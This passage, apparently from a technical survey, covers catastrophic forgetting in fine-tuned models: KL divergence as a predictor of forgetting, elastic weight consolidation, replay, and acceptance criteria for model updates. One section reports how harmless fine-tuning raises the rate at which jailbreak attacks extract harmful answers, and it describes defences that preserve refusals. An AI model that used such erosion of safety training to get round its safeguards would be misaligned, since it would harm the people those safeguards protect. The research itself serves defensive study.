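### Divergence from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues also claim that a developer can predict forgetting without testing any old task. Their predictor is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers to new-task questions have moved from those of the starting model:

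$$D_{new} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here x is a question from the new task, y is a possible answer, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the answer probabilities before and after the update. The divergence is zero if the update leaves these probabilities unchanged.

A task often has many correct solutions, and some are closer than others to what the model already does. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, a second correct answer 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers equally can remove the wrong ones and keep the ratio, which gives 75% and 25%. Supervised training on only the second answer pushes that answer to 100%. The divergence from the new probabilities to the old is 0.92 for reinforcement learning and 2.30 for supervised training. Shenfeld and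 colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the fully correct solution that minimizes this divergence.

They tested the prediction on a small image network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They then trained it on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The divergence on digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language-model experiments, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

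The toy task also made it possible to calculate which correct labels would change the network least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is strong evidence that, at least in this setting, the answers a model learns affect forgetting more than the training algorithm does.

Divergence predicts forgetting less reliably in other settings. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested this relationship on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset of new knowledge, larger divergence was associated with greater forgetting of mathematics and instruction following. On a biomedical dataset, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation is based on only six data points, so these results cast doubt on a general law but do not refute it.

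Luo and colleagues object that the divergence on new questions need not reveal what has happened to answers on old ones. They prove a bound that uses the old tasks instead:

$$|\text{change in old-task reward}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,D_{old}}$$

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $D_{old}$ is the average divergence per token on old-task questions. The bound holds for any update, but it is loose for long answers. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires a divergence of no more than 0.00002 per token. Calculating $D_{old}$ also requires old-task questions, and the original predictor was meant to avoid needing them.

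Many reinforcement-learning methods penalize divergence, but usually only on the new task. Chen and colleagues found that removing this penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of their experiments. Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit from the penalty across three model sizes, although it raised final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2% on the 4-billion-parameter model. Luo and colleagues' method limits changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. With it, average accuracy fell from 69.7% just after learning to 67.3% at the end.

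Divergence on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting that takes little compute to measure. But a small value does not show that the model has kept a particular old skill, so a developer who needs that skill still has to test for it.

### Erased and unreachable knowledge

A model that answers wrongly after an update may still have the knowledge in its weights. Harmon and colleagues found that when multiple-choice options were numbers, some programming models answered with the number instead of the option's letter. For the models that added code to their answers, a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Those examples showed the format but did not contain the missing facts, so they would not have helped if the knowledge had been erased.

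*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), an earlier paper that Harmon and colleagues summarise, similarly concludes that fine-tuning distorts how a model infers which task it faces but does not erase its ability to do the task. A model trained on one kind of request may treat other requests as if they were of that kind.

Zheng and colleagues use retraining as evidence in their work on "spurious forgetting". If brief retraining restores an old skill that originally took much longer to learn, the weights probably still held much of what the skill requires. The early relearning tests on small networks relied on the same reasoning.

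The strength of this evidence depends on what the retraining data contain. If they include the test answers, the model may simply have relearned them. A better test is to retrain the model on some examples of the old skill, test it on others it has not seen since the update, and do the same with a comparison model that never had the skill. If only the first model recovers, something useful must have survived the update.

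Recovery of a skill does not show that every fact has survived. A model may start answering medical questions again but still have lost the dose of a particular drug. Recovery in one experiment also does not show that most forgetting is reversible in this way. A better prompt or a few examples may restore access to a skill, but a developer has to teach erased facts again.

### Loss of safety behaviour

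In a longer test of how harmless fine-tuning weakens safety, Bach and colleagues trained three models in turn on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They measured the share of attacks that succeeded in extracting harmful answers, averaged over the four stages, and compared it with backward transfer on the ordinary tasks:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, ordinary training | With selected examples | Backward transfer, ordinary training | With selected examples |
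|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 10.2% | −1.7 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 18.3% | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 6.0% | −18.5 | −4.3 |

Under ordinary training, Llama forgot nothing on average across the ordinary tasks, but nearly half of the attacks on it succeeded. Qwen3 forgot the most on those tasks but had the lowest attack success rate.

The "selected examples" are chosen by a method that keeps only training examples with medium-sized gradients. In the Qwen2.5 test with 3,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate reached 18.4% with the largest-gradient examples, but only 5.8% with the medium-gradient ones. Many of the large-gradient examples had very short answers, unlike the longer ones the model normally gives. Bach and colleagues suggest that such examples push the model back towards its behaviour before safety training.

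The improvement in backward transfer from −18.5 to −4.3 is for accuracy on ordinary tasks and appears only on Qwen3. The safety gain appears on all three models, but part of it may come from training on less data. On Llama, choosing examples at random reduced the attack success rate from 44.2% to 31.9%, while choosing them by gradient reduced it to 18.3%. The method also uses about 51% more compute.

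Sabbaghi and colleagues examined how safety declines as a model moves away from its starting point. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and a Mistral model, to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics using a range of learning rates and training lengths. Safety scores fell as the divergence from the safety-trained model grew, but they fell less in the larger models. General helpfulness also declined, in all the models once the divergence reached about 0.3 per token.

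Their remedy comes before the later fine-tuning. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward r, which a model can achieve even if some of its answers are very poor. They maximise a different quantity, which gives bad answers more weight:

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\lambda}$$

The approximation holds when λ is large. A model that always scores 0.5 gets 0.5 on this measure. With λ = 2, a model that scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half gets about 0.44, although its average is also 0.5. The method therefore favours consistent answers. The derivation shows that the reward for these answers also holds up best when later training shifts the model's behaviour by a limited amount.

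The method preserved refusals better than GRPO when Sabbaghi and colleagues later fine-tuned the models on mathematics or general instructions. It also helped preserve ordinary skills. After the programming training that cut the GRPO-trained model's mathematics score from 73.0% to 42.3%, a model trained with the new method still scored 64.5%, and the two were almost equally good at programming. But the method has to be used during the original training, so it can't help a developer who starts from someone else's finished model.

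## Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) restrains the weights that an old task depends on and leaves the others freer to learn a new one. It adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as a weight moves away from its old value, and the penalty is steeper for weights that matter more to the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs of different stiffness, each tying one weight to its old value. They took the idea for EWC partly from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged, and if experimenters erase the enlarged parts, the mouse loses the skill. EWC applies only to weight updates, since a text update changes no weights.

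### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Bayes' rule describes how to revise probabilities when new data arrive. Suppose a network has learned task A from data $D_A$. The posterior $p(\theta \mid D_A)$ is the probability of each setting of the weights θ, given those data. When data $D_B$ from a second task arrive, this posterior becomes the new prior:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B \mid D_A)$$

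The first term on the right is the training loss on task B with its sign reversed. The last term does not depend on the weights, so it has no effect on training. The middle term contains everything the old data contribute, so a learner that stored it exactly could discard the old data without forgetting.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, so EWC approximates it. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the derivation in full. As with the old loss, only the curvature matters near the optimum $\theta^*$ that training on task A reached:

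$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*) + \text{constant}$$

This treats the posterior as a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the old weights, a step known as the Laplace approximation. H is again the matrix of second derivatives. If the network predicts the old data almost perfectly, H is roughly the number of old examples $N_A$ times the Fisher information matrix F, which is easier to compute. The matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, or four billion billion entries for a model with two billion weights. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal, one number $F_i$ per weight, and treats all other entries as zero. The training loss becomes

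$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

The factor λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Huszár shows that it replaces $N_A$, and that Kirkpatrick and colleagues made it adjustable to better control the approximation. If $\mathcal{L}_B$ is an average over $N_B$ new examples, as in most training code, the derivation implies a λ of $N_A/N_B$. A model that learned from a trillion tokens and now trains on ten million more would need a λ of 100,000. In practice, developers choose λ by trial and error.

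### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much the model's output probabilities change when a weight changes slightly. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the definition for one weight:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2_{\theta=\theta^*}\right]$$

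Here x is an input from the old task, and y is an answer sampled from the model's predictions, not taken from the dataset's labels. Consider a model with one weight w that answers "yes" with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The squared gradient is $(1-p)^2$ for "yes" and $p^2$ for "no", and weighting each by the probability of its answer gives $F = p(1-p)$. The weight's importance is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99 or 0.01.

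Near a minimum, the Fisher information equals the second derivative of the loss, yet computing it takes only first derivatives. It is also never negative, so the penalty never rewards a weight for moving away. With these pieces, the procedure is:

1. Train the model on the old task and save the weights.
2. Run old-task examples through the trained model. For each weight, square the gradient on each example and average the squares.
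3. Train on the new task with the penalised loss. At each step, the penalty pulls weight i back towards its old value with a force of $\lambda F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)$.
4. Before a further task, repeat the second step on the task just learned.

The old data are no longer needed after the second step. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of weights and examples. The method stores two extra numbers per weight, the old value and the importance, or 14 billion numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model. LoRA greatly reduces this number. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) describes a setup that freezes the original weights and trains only two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

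### A two-weight example

Suppose a model has two weights, both at 0 after training on an old task with the loss $\tfrac12(10w_1^2+0.1w_2^2)$. The old task is a hundred times more sensitive to the first weight than to the second. The new task has the loss $\tfrac12\left((w_1-1)^2+(w_2-1)^2\right)$, which is lowest at (1, 1). Taking the curvatures 10 and 0.1 as the importances, four ways of training give these results:

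| Training | Final weights | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (1, 1) | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equal penalty, strength 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Equal penalty, strength 6.8 | (0.13, 0.13) | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.08 | 0.42 |

EWC almost freezes the first weight and lets the second move most of the way to its best value for the new task. Penalizing both weights equally can protect the old task just as well, but only at a strength that leaves the new loss at 0.76 instead of 0.42. In this example, EWC also reaches exactly the same weights as training on both tasks together, because the old loss is quadratic and has no term that combines the two weights.

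If the old loss is instead $5(w_1-w_2)^2$, only the difference between the weights matters, so moving both to 1 leaves the loss unchanged. But each weight on its own has a curvature of 10, so the diagonal approximation gives the move a penalty of 10. EWC with λ = 1 therefore stops near (0.09, 0.09) and learns little, although the model could have learned the new task completely without increasing the old loss.

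The diagonal approximation can also underestimate the damage. If the old loss is $5(w_1+w_2)^2$, moving to (1, 1) increases it by 20, but the diagonal penalty is again 10. Both losses have the same diagonal, so EWC applies the same penalty to a harmless joint movement as to one that increases the old loss by twice the penalty.

Such dependence between weights is common in language models. In LoRA, the update is the product of two matrices, so doubling one and halving the other doesn't change the model's behaviour, but an EWC penalty on their individual entries still penalises the change. For models that generate images, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the diagonal with a matrix built from a single direction. This matrix needs only one number per weight, and it would give the exact increase in loss in both two-weight cases above, because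 each loss depends on a single combination of the weights. But a language model with many old skills probably has many such directions.

### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they picked a new random order and rearranged the pixels of every image in that order. Earlier methods had handled at most two such tasks in sequence. With EWC, the network learned a longer sequence and its average error grew only modestly. Its early layers used largely separate weights for tasks with very different pixel orders, while the layers near the output shared weights between tasks, since the ten possible answers stayed the same.

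Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. EWC again reduced forgetting, especially of the first task, and slightly slowed the learning of later ones. But they could not fully match the original accuracy, and on ten scrambled tasks EWC clearly helped only the first. Very high values of λ sometimes made training diverge. The two-weight example shows why: with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the first weight's distance from its resting point by 0.9 − λ, so if λ is above 1.9, the weight overshoots further at every step.

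For the Atari experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew sets of ten games from 19 that a single network could learn to play at human level. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level, so the maximum total was 10. The total stayed below 1 with plain training. With EWC at λ = 400, the network learned several games but did not reach the combined score of ten separate networks.

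That system combined EWC with other protections. Its network had about four times as many parameters as the standard one, and a few of them were specific to each game. A separate component recognised which game was on the screen. The system also kept recent experience from each game and replayed it during training. The comparison with plain training therefore shows what EWC can add to a system designed for many tasks, but not what it does alone.

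Kirkpatrick and colleagues also checked their importance estimates by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise that was smaller on the important weights hurt the score less than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were informative. They then confined the noise to directions that, by the Fisher estimate, should have no effect on the network. This hurt the score as much as the noise that was smaller on the important weights. They concluded that the method underestimated the uncertainty about which weights are unimportant, and that this was probably its main limitation.

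### Three or more tasks

The derivation covers two tasks. For a third, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed one penalty for moving away from the weights learned for task A and another for moving away from those learned for task B. Huszár objects that this counts task A twice. The network learned task B under a penalty that already kept its weights near those for A, so the second set of weights reflects both tasks.

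In an example with one weight, tasks A and B have the same curvature of 1, and the loss is lowest at 0 for A and at 1 for B. After learning B with EWC, the weight is at 0.5, the best compromise. During a third task, separate penalties centred on 0 and 0.5 would together pull the weight towards 0.25, which favours A. Huszár's corrected version uses a single penalty centred on the latest weights, here 0.5, with a strength equal to the sum of the importances from all earlier tasks. Storage then stays constant however many tasks the model learns.

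The bias may never show up in an experiment. Huszár points out that giving later tasks a larger λ can offset it, and an automatic search for good values of λ may do this by accident.

### Errors in the estimated importance

Programs that implement EWC compute different quantities under the name of Fisher information. The original paper did not specify the calculation or come with official code, and van de Ven found several versions in use. He compared five of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which he divided into five tasks of two classes each. These are the final accuracies at the best λ for each version, averaged over 30 runs:

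| How the importance was computed | Accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| All possible answers, all old examples | 84.9 | 972 |
| All possible answers, 500 old examples | 84.6 | 668 |
| One answer drawn from the model's predictions | 83.8 | 817 |
| The correct answer only | 83.3 | 817 |
| The correct answer only, in batches of 128 | 83.4 | 667 |
| No EWC | 69.5 | 627 |

The first method follows the definition exactly. The batched method, which van de Ven believes is the most common in this field, sums the gradients of many examples before squaring them. If two examples have gradients of +3 and −3, their squares average 9, but the square of their sum is 0, so a weight that matters to both can appear unimportant.

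Van de Ven recommends the exact calculation, on fewer examples if computing time is short. This is sensible, but the evidence for it is not strong. The 1.5-point gap between the exact and batched methods is only about 1.7 times its standard error if the runs are independent, and on an easier set of digit tasks the best results were almost identical. Using any of these penalties made far more difference than the choice among them. The methods differed more clearly in their best λ, which was orders of magnitude larger for the batched method than for the exact one, so a λ copied from another paper can be far too small or far too large.

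Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, found that the version of EWC that uses only correct answers gives a task less protection when the model has learned it well. For the weights that feed into class k, the importance is proportional to $(p_k-y_k)^2$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the class and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When a model is confidently right, $p_k$ and $y_k$ are nearly equal and the importance almost vanishes. If the model gives the correct class 99% probability, for example, the factor for that class is 0.0001. EWC measures importance at the end of training, when models tend to be confident and this factor is therefore small.

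The exact Fisher information also shrinks with confidence, though more slowly. In the one-weight model above it is 0.0099 at 99%, a hundred times the value for the correct-answer version. The loss of a confident model is flat near its optimum, so neither version is wrong about the local curvature, but the loss gets steeper farther away. At 99% confidence, w is about 4.6. If an update lowers it by 5, the penalty with the exact Fisher information and λ = 1 is 0.12, but the actual loss rises by 0.91.

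Liu and Chang propose reversing the sign of the model's raw scores before computing the importance. A confidently correct model then looks confidently wrong, and the factor for the correct class rises to nearly 1. They tested this on 100 classes of ImageNet, starting with 50 and adding five at a time. After ten additions, accuracy over all classes was 58.9%, compared with 5.8% for standard EWC. They also trained an image-and-text model on four tasks in turn. By the end, standard EWC had lost 91% of the model's gain on the second task, and the new version had lost 27%. Both learned the last task equally well, but even the new version lost half of the gain on the first task.

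The difference from standard EWC may be smaller than the comparison suggests, for two reasons. Liu and Chang built their image experiments on PyCIL, which van de Ven lists among the libraries that use the batched calculation, so their baseline was probably not EWC at its best. Their models also had to choose among all classes learned so far, whereas van de Ven's only had to choose between the two classes of a known task, which is much easier. The reversed scores no longer estimate the curvature of the old loss, so the derivation from Bayes' rule does not justify them, and the support for them is experimental.

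### EWC in language models

Without the original training data, a developer has to measure importance on a substitute. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 further on Lithuanian web text, using MMLU as the substitute for estimating the Fisher information. They updated all the weights and tried six values of λ: 0, 10², 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹². They tested each model on seven benchmarks in English and Lithuanian.

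Without the penalty, average accuracy fell sharply. Mathematical ability declined because the web text contained hardly any mathematics, but it was preserved when λ was above about 10⁶. Above about 10¹¹, the model's scores were close to those of the original Gemma2, which suggests that it had stopped learning. No values between 10⁹ and 10¹² were tested, so the exact point at which learning stopped is uncertain.

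Between these extremes, EWC reduced the losses on all seven English benchmarks and raised scores above their original level on five of the seven Lithuanian ones. Šliogeris and colleagues suggest that knowledge the model had acquired in English also helps it answer in Lithuanian, so protecting that knowledge benefits both languages. The model's Lithuanian answers tended to become less fluent at the highest values of λ. The MMLU scores are weaker evidence because the same benchmark was used to estimate the parameter importances. Šliogeris and colleagues did not compare EWC with other methods or establish how to choose λ. Each value took about four hours on eight H100 processors.

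*GAIN* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for an older model, GPT-2 Large, which learned several domains of text in sequence through LoRA. With λ at 1,000, the model got 3.3% worse on earlier domains. It got 5.3% better on them at 10,000 and 11.7% better at 100,000, but each increase left it less well adapted to the new domain. The paper's own method, which rescales existing weights, did better than the strongest EWC setting on both the earlier domains and the new one, and trained about a third as many parameters.

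### Replay and penalties on changed outputs

Replay mixes stored or generated examples of old tasks into the training on a new one. It uses the old loss directly on those examples, so it avoids the errors of EWC's diagonal approximation. In the example where only the difference between two weights matters, replay would let the model move to (1, 1). Liu and Chang list privacy and unrepresentative samples among its drawbacks, besides the storage needed for old data. Šliogeris and colleagues mention that a generative model can produce its own replay examples, which helps when the original data are unavailable.

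Another option is to penalise changes in what the model outputs, wherever its weights go. The best-known method of this kind is Learning without Forgetting, which keeps a frozen copy of the old model and compares the two on the same inputs. In the form that Šliogeris and colleagues give, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\!\left(p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\right)$$

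The last term is the KL divergence between the old and new answer probabilities. For a small weight change Δ, it is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where F is the full Fisher matrix. EWC can therefore be seen as a low-compute approximation to an output penalty on old-task inputs that ignores interactions between weights and assumes small changes. The output penalty needs neither simplification, but it requires running the old model alongside the new one during training. It also needs old-task inputs to protect old answers reliably, because divergence on new questions may not reflect changes on old ones.

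Wang and colleagues compared all three approaches on a sequence of eight tasks. Their replay methods stored 1% of each old task's examples. These are the results for Llama3-8B in one of three task orders, where GSM8K is the school mathematics test and was not among the eight tasks:

| Method | GSM8K (%) | Final average on the eight tasks | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training of all weights | 2.9 | 39.2 | −10.7 |
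| EWC, λ = 0.5 | 3.3 | 33.0 | −10.1 |
| Output penalty | 3.0 | 33.1 | −9.9 |
| Replay after each task | 2.1 | 38.6 | −2.9 |
| Replay during each task | 3.1 | 45.5 | −2.0 |
| Plain LoRA | 44.2 | 46.0 | −4.4 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 51.6 | 49.6 | −0.9 |

Replay protected the eight tasks far better than either penalty, even with so few examples. But it did not help with mathematics, which was not in the replayed data. On a programming test that was also outside the sequence, plain training, EWC, the output penalty and both kinds of replay all scored zero. Training fewer parameters with LoRA preserved much more of these older abilities than any method that updated all the weights.

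The poor result for EWC has at least two possible explanations. First, the experiment treated the original training data as unavailable, so the importances could be computed only from the eight tasks and not from mathematics in general. In the Gemma2 study, where they were computed from MMLU, mathematical ability survived. Second, λ may have been too low. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 throughout, and in this task order the model forgot about as much with EWC as with plain training. In another order, though, EWC improved backward transfer from −28.8 to −6.7, so the penalty was not always too weak to help.

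A fairer test would vary λ and compare the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting, as with the learning rate in the comparisons of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, call the set of best trade-offs the learning–forgetting frontier. Testing EWC at a single λ gives one point, which may not be on EWC's frontier.

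### Why a penalty is not a bound

A developer may want to guarantee that an update lowers performance on an old task by no more than one percentage point. EWC has no setting for this, because λ is not in units of performance. λ weights an estimate of the old task's loss against the new task's loss, so the drop in old performance depends on how much the update can reduce the new loss.

In the two-weight example, λ = 1 kept the old loss at 0.08. Suppose the new task's loss is lowest at (10, 10) instead of (1, 1), and nothing else changes. With λ still at 1, the old loss reaches 8.26, more than plain training caused in the original example. Holding it to 0.08 would take a λ of about 68. For simple problems like this one, some λ will meet any given limit on the old loss, but that λ differs for each new task. The developer can find it only by training the model and measuring the result.

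Values of λ from other studies are of little help. The language-model experiments above used values from 0.5 to 10¹², and the same value can have different effects depending on how the program computes the Fisher information and whether it averages or sums the loss.

One could use the penalty itself to measure damage. Huszár suggests that separate, corrected penalties for each task can approximately track changes in performance on that task. They could serve as a rough warning, but they have the same faults as the estimates behind them. The penalty would give 10 where the true value is 20, and 0.12 where the loss rises by 0.91. It also estimates loss, and the same rise in loss can accompany a large or small drop in the number of correct answers.

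Gradient Episodic Memory, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced along with their accuracy measures, is closer to a bound. It stores examples of each old task and changes any training step that would, to first order, raise the loss on them. Loss on an old task can still rise, because steps have a finite size and the stored examples are only a sample of the task. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the method's backward transfer was −10.2, about the same as for plain training.

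EWC's procedure does not test the model on the old task after the update. Kirkpatrick and colleagues included such a test in some of their digit experiments, to give the rival method, dropout, the best possible chance. If the error on the tasks seen so far rose for more than five steps in a row, they stopped training on the current task and went back to the weights with the lowest average error on earlier ones. When Loke and colleagues copied this rule, forgetting triggered it so early that most tasks got only about two passes through the data. The rule also used only an average, so it did not limit how much performance on any single task could fall.

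## Acceptance criteria and what it means to bound a regression

A developer who wants to limit the damage from an update has to test the updated system and reject it if it has lost too much. The acceptance criterion is the rule for that decision, and the developer fixes it before seeing any results. It compares the incumbent, the version now in use, with the candidate, the proposed replacement, on a shared set of test cases called the probe set. The candidate replaces the incumbent if the results satisfy the criterion and is rejected otherwise. The step that applies the criterion is called the gate. Because it needs only test results, it can be used for text updates as well as weight updates.

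The regression bound is the part of an acceptance criterion that limits losses, and the margin sets how much loss it tolerates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) defines the margin ε in terms of Δ, the candidate's true score minus the incumbent's. An update is unacceptable if Δ ≤ −ε, tolerable if −ε < Δ ≤ 0, and an improvement if Δ > 0. With a margin of one percentage point, a true loss of half a point is tolerable, but a true loss of two points is unacceptable.

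Δ is defined over all the tasks the system might face, but the gate uses only the difference measured on the probe set. A candidate can therefore satisfy the bound in testing and violate it in use, which is one kind of false acceptance. The other kind is adopting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent.

### Four forms of the criterion

Suppose that the probe set has N cases, and that the candidate fixes G cases the incumbent gets wrong and breaks L cases it gets right. Let $a_{old}$ and $a_{new}$ be the accuracies of incumbent and candidate, m the margin and k a limit on the number of broken cases. Now take 100 cases, of which the incumbent gets 90 right and the candidate 91, with nine fixed and eight broken. With m = 0 and k = 5, four common criteria give different verdicts:

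| Criterion | Formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No fall in the average beyond the margin | $a_{new} \ge a_{old} - m$ | Accept |
| No fall on any task beyond the margin | $a_{new,j} \ge a_{old,j} - m$ for every task j | Depends on the tasks |
| No newly failed case | $L = 0$ | Reject |
| Net gain with a limit on broken cases | $G - L > 0$ and $L \le k$ | Reject |

Under the per-task criterion, with the cases divided into four tasks of 25, the candidate passes if each task has two broken cases and at least two fixed ones, because no task gets worse. But if all eight broken cases belong to one task on which the incumbent got 24 of 25 right, accuracy on that task falls from 96% to 64%, and the candidate fails even with a margin of 30 points. The result under the last criterion depends just as heavily on k, because the candidate passes if k is eight or more.

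With zero margins, the first three criteria in the table are ordered from least to most strict. A candidate that breaks no case can't lose accuracy on any task, and one that doesn't lose accuracy on any task can't lose it on average. Neither implication holds in reverse.

The average criterion does limit broken cases indirectly, since every broken case beyond the margin needs a fixed one to offset it, and only cases the incumbent got wrong can be fixed:

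$$L \le N(1-a_{old}) + mN$$

If a new model only has to match the incumbent's average accuracy, it can fail cases the incumbent got right, as long as it makes up for them on cases the incumbent got wrong. This criterion protects fewer of the incumbent's correct answers when the incumbent is weaker. On a test of 100 cases, the new model can fail at most 10 of the cases the incumbent got right if the incumbent scored 90, but up to 40 if it scored 60.

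*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) uses the average criterion with a margin of zero in a loop that repairs an agent's prompts and code. The loop adopts a repair if the score on held-out questions does not fall. Nakajima found this too permissive when the incumbent already scores well, because it accepts changes in score no larger than the test's noise. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) allows a stricter version with a minimum gain γ and a separate limit on how much performance can fall on tasks the agent should retain. A minimum gain of two points would reject the candidate in the example, regardless of which cases it broke.

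A developer can also treat some failures as more serious than others. *ETA* (2026), which describes agents that act in physical or simulated environments, rejects any candidate that shows no gain on held-out tasks or introduces a single safety regression. This makes sense if breaking a safety rule does far more harm than failing a task, but the developer must decide beforehand which cases to protect.

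### Negative flips

Software engineers have long rerun old tests after an update to catch new faults. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) applied this practice to image classifiers. Their example is a photo manager whose new version makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels some photos that the old version labelled correctly. They call each such case a negative flip, and define the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases.

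Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If the first network was right on half of those images and the second on the other half, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of images without improving accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, an early image network, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 introduced errors on about 3%. A lower error rate therefore doesn't guarantee few regressions. A new model can also cause fewer regressions at the same error rate if more of its mistakes are on cases the old model already got wrong.

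*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same in language tasks such as recognising paraphrases. Retraining a BERT model (an early language model) with a different random seed broke 2.3% to 4.2% of cases on four tasks. On one of them, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but broke 2.8% of cases, eight times the gain. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that, for outputs with internal structure, changing only the random seed broke at least 1.55% of cases. A criterion that allowed no broken cases would have rejected all of these updates.

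In *MUSCLE*, a study from Apple, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied the count to larger language models. They fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text. Updating from Llama 1 to Llama 2 hardly changed accuracy, which went from 72.74% to 72.91%, but it broke 10.27% of cases, so it must have fixed 10.44%.

They also count changes that a flip rate misses. A model may replace one wrong answer with another, which can upset users who have learned to work around the old mistake. For summaries, which are rarely simply right or wrong, they count how many score lower than before. After the same Llama update, 49% of summaries scored lower, although the average score rose slightly. Many of those drops may be too small for a reader to notice, so a bound on such scores needs to set both how large a drop counts as a regression and how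 many such drops are allowed.

To reduce regressions, MUSCLE trains an extra adapter on the new model. Training pulls the adapter towards the new model when it predicts the right next token and towards the old model when it predicts a wrong one. On HellaSwag, this cut the flip rate, the share of cases the update broke, from 10.27% to 6.10% and raised accuracy to 79.53%. It helped far less when the new model was much better than the old, and in one such update the flip rate rose slightly.

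Later work uses the same count for other purposes. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits the number of correct answers that a model may lose when it learns to decline unanswerable questions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which correct answers a model would lose in an update. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, while measures of divergence between the old and new models helped more often with code and harder mathematics.

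They then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the best of three examples, this repaired 29.4% of the broken cases and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The other two showed no clear gain, because using the old model also loses some of the new model's corrections. They had also chosen the signals after seeing the results, so a developer could not count on the same benefit.

Yan and colleagues divide the number of flips by all cases, while Sheng and Lu divide it by the cases the old model got right. In the example of 100 cases, the flip rate is therefore 8% under the first definition and 8.9% under the second, so the candidate meets a limit of 8.5% only under the first.

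### Limits during training

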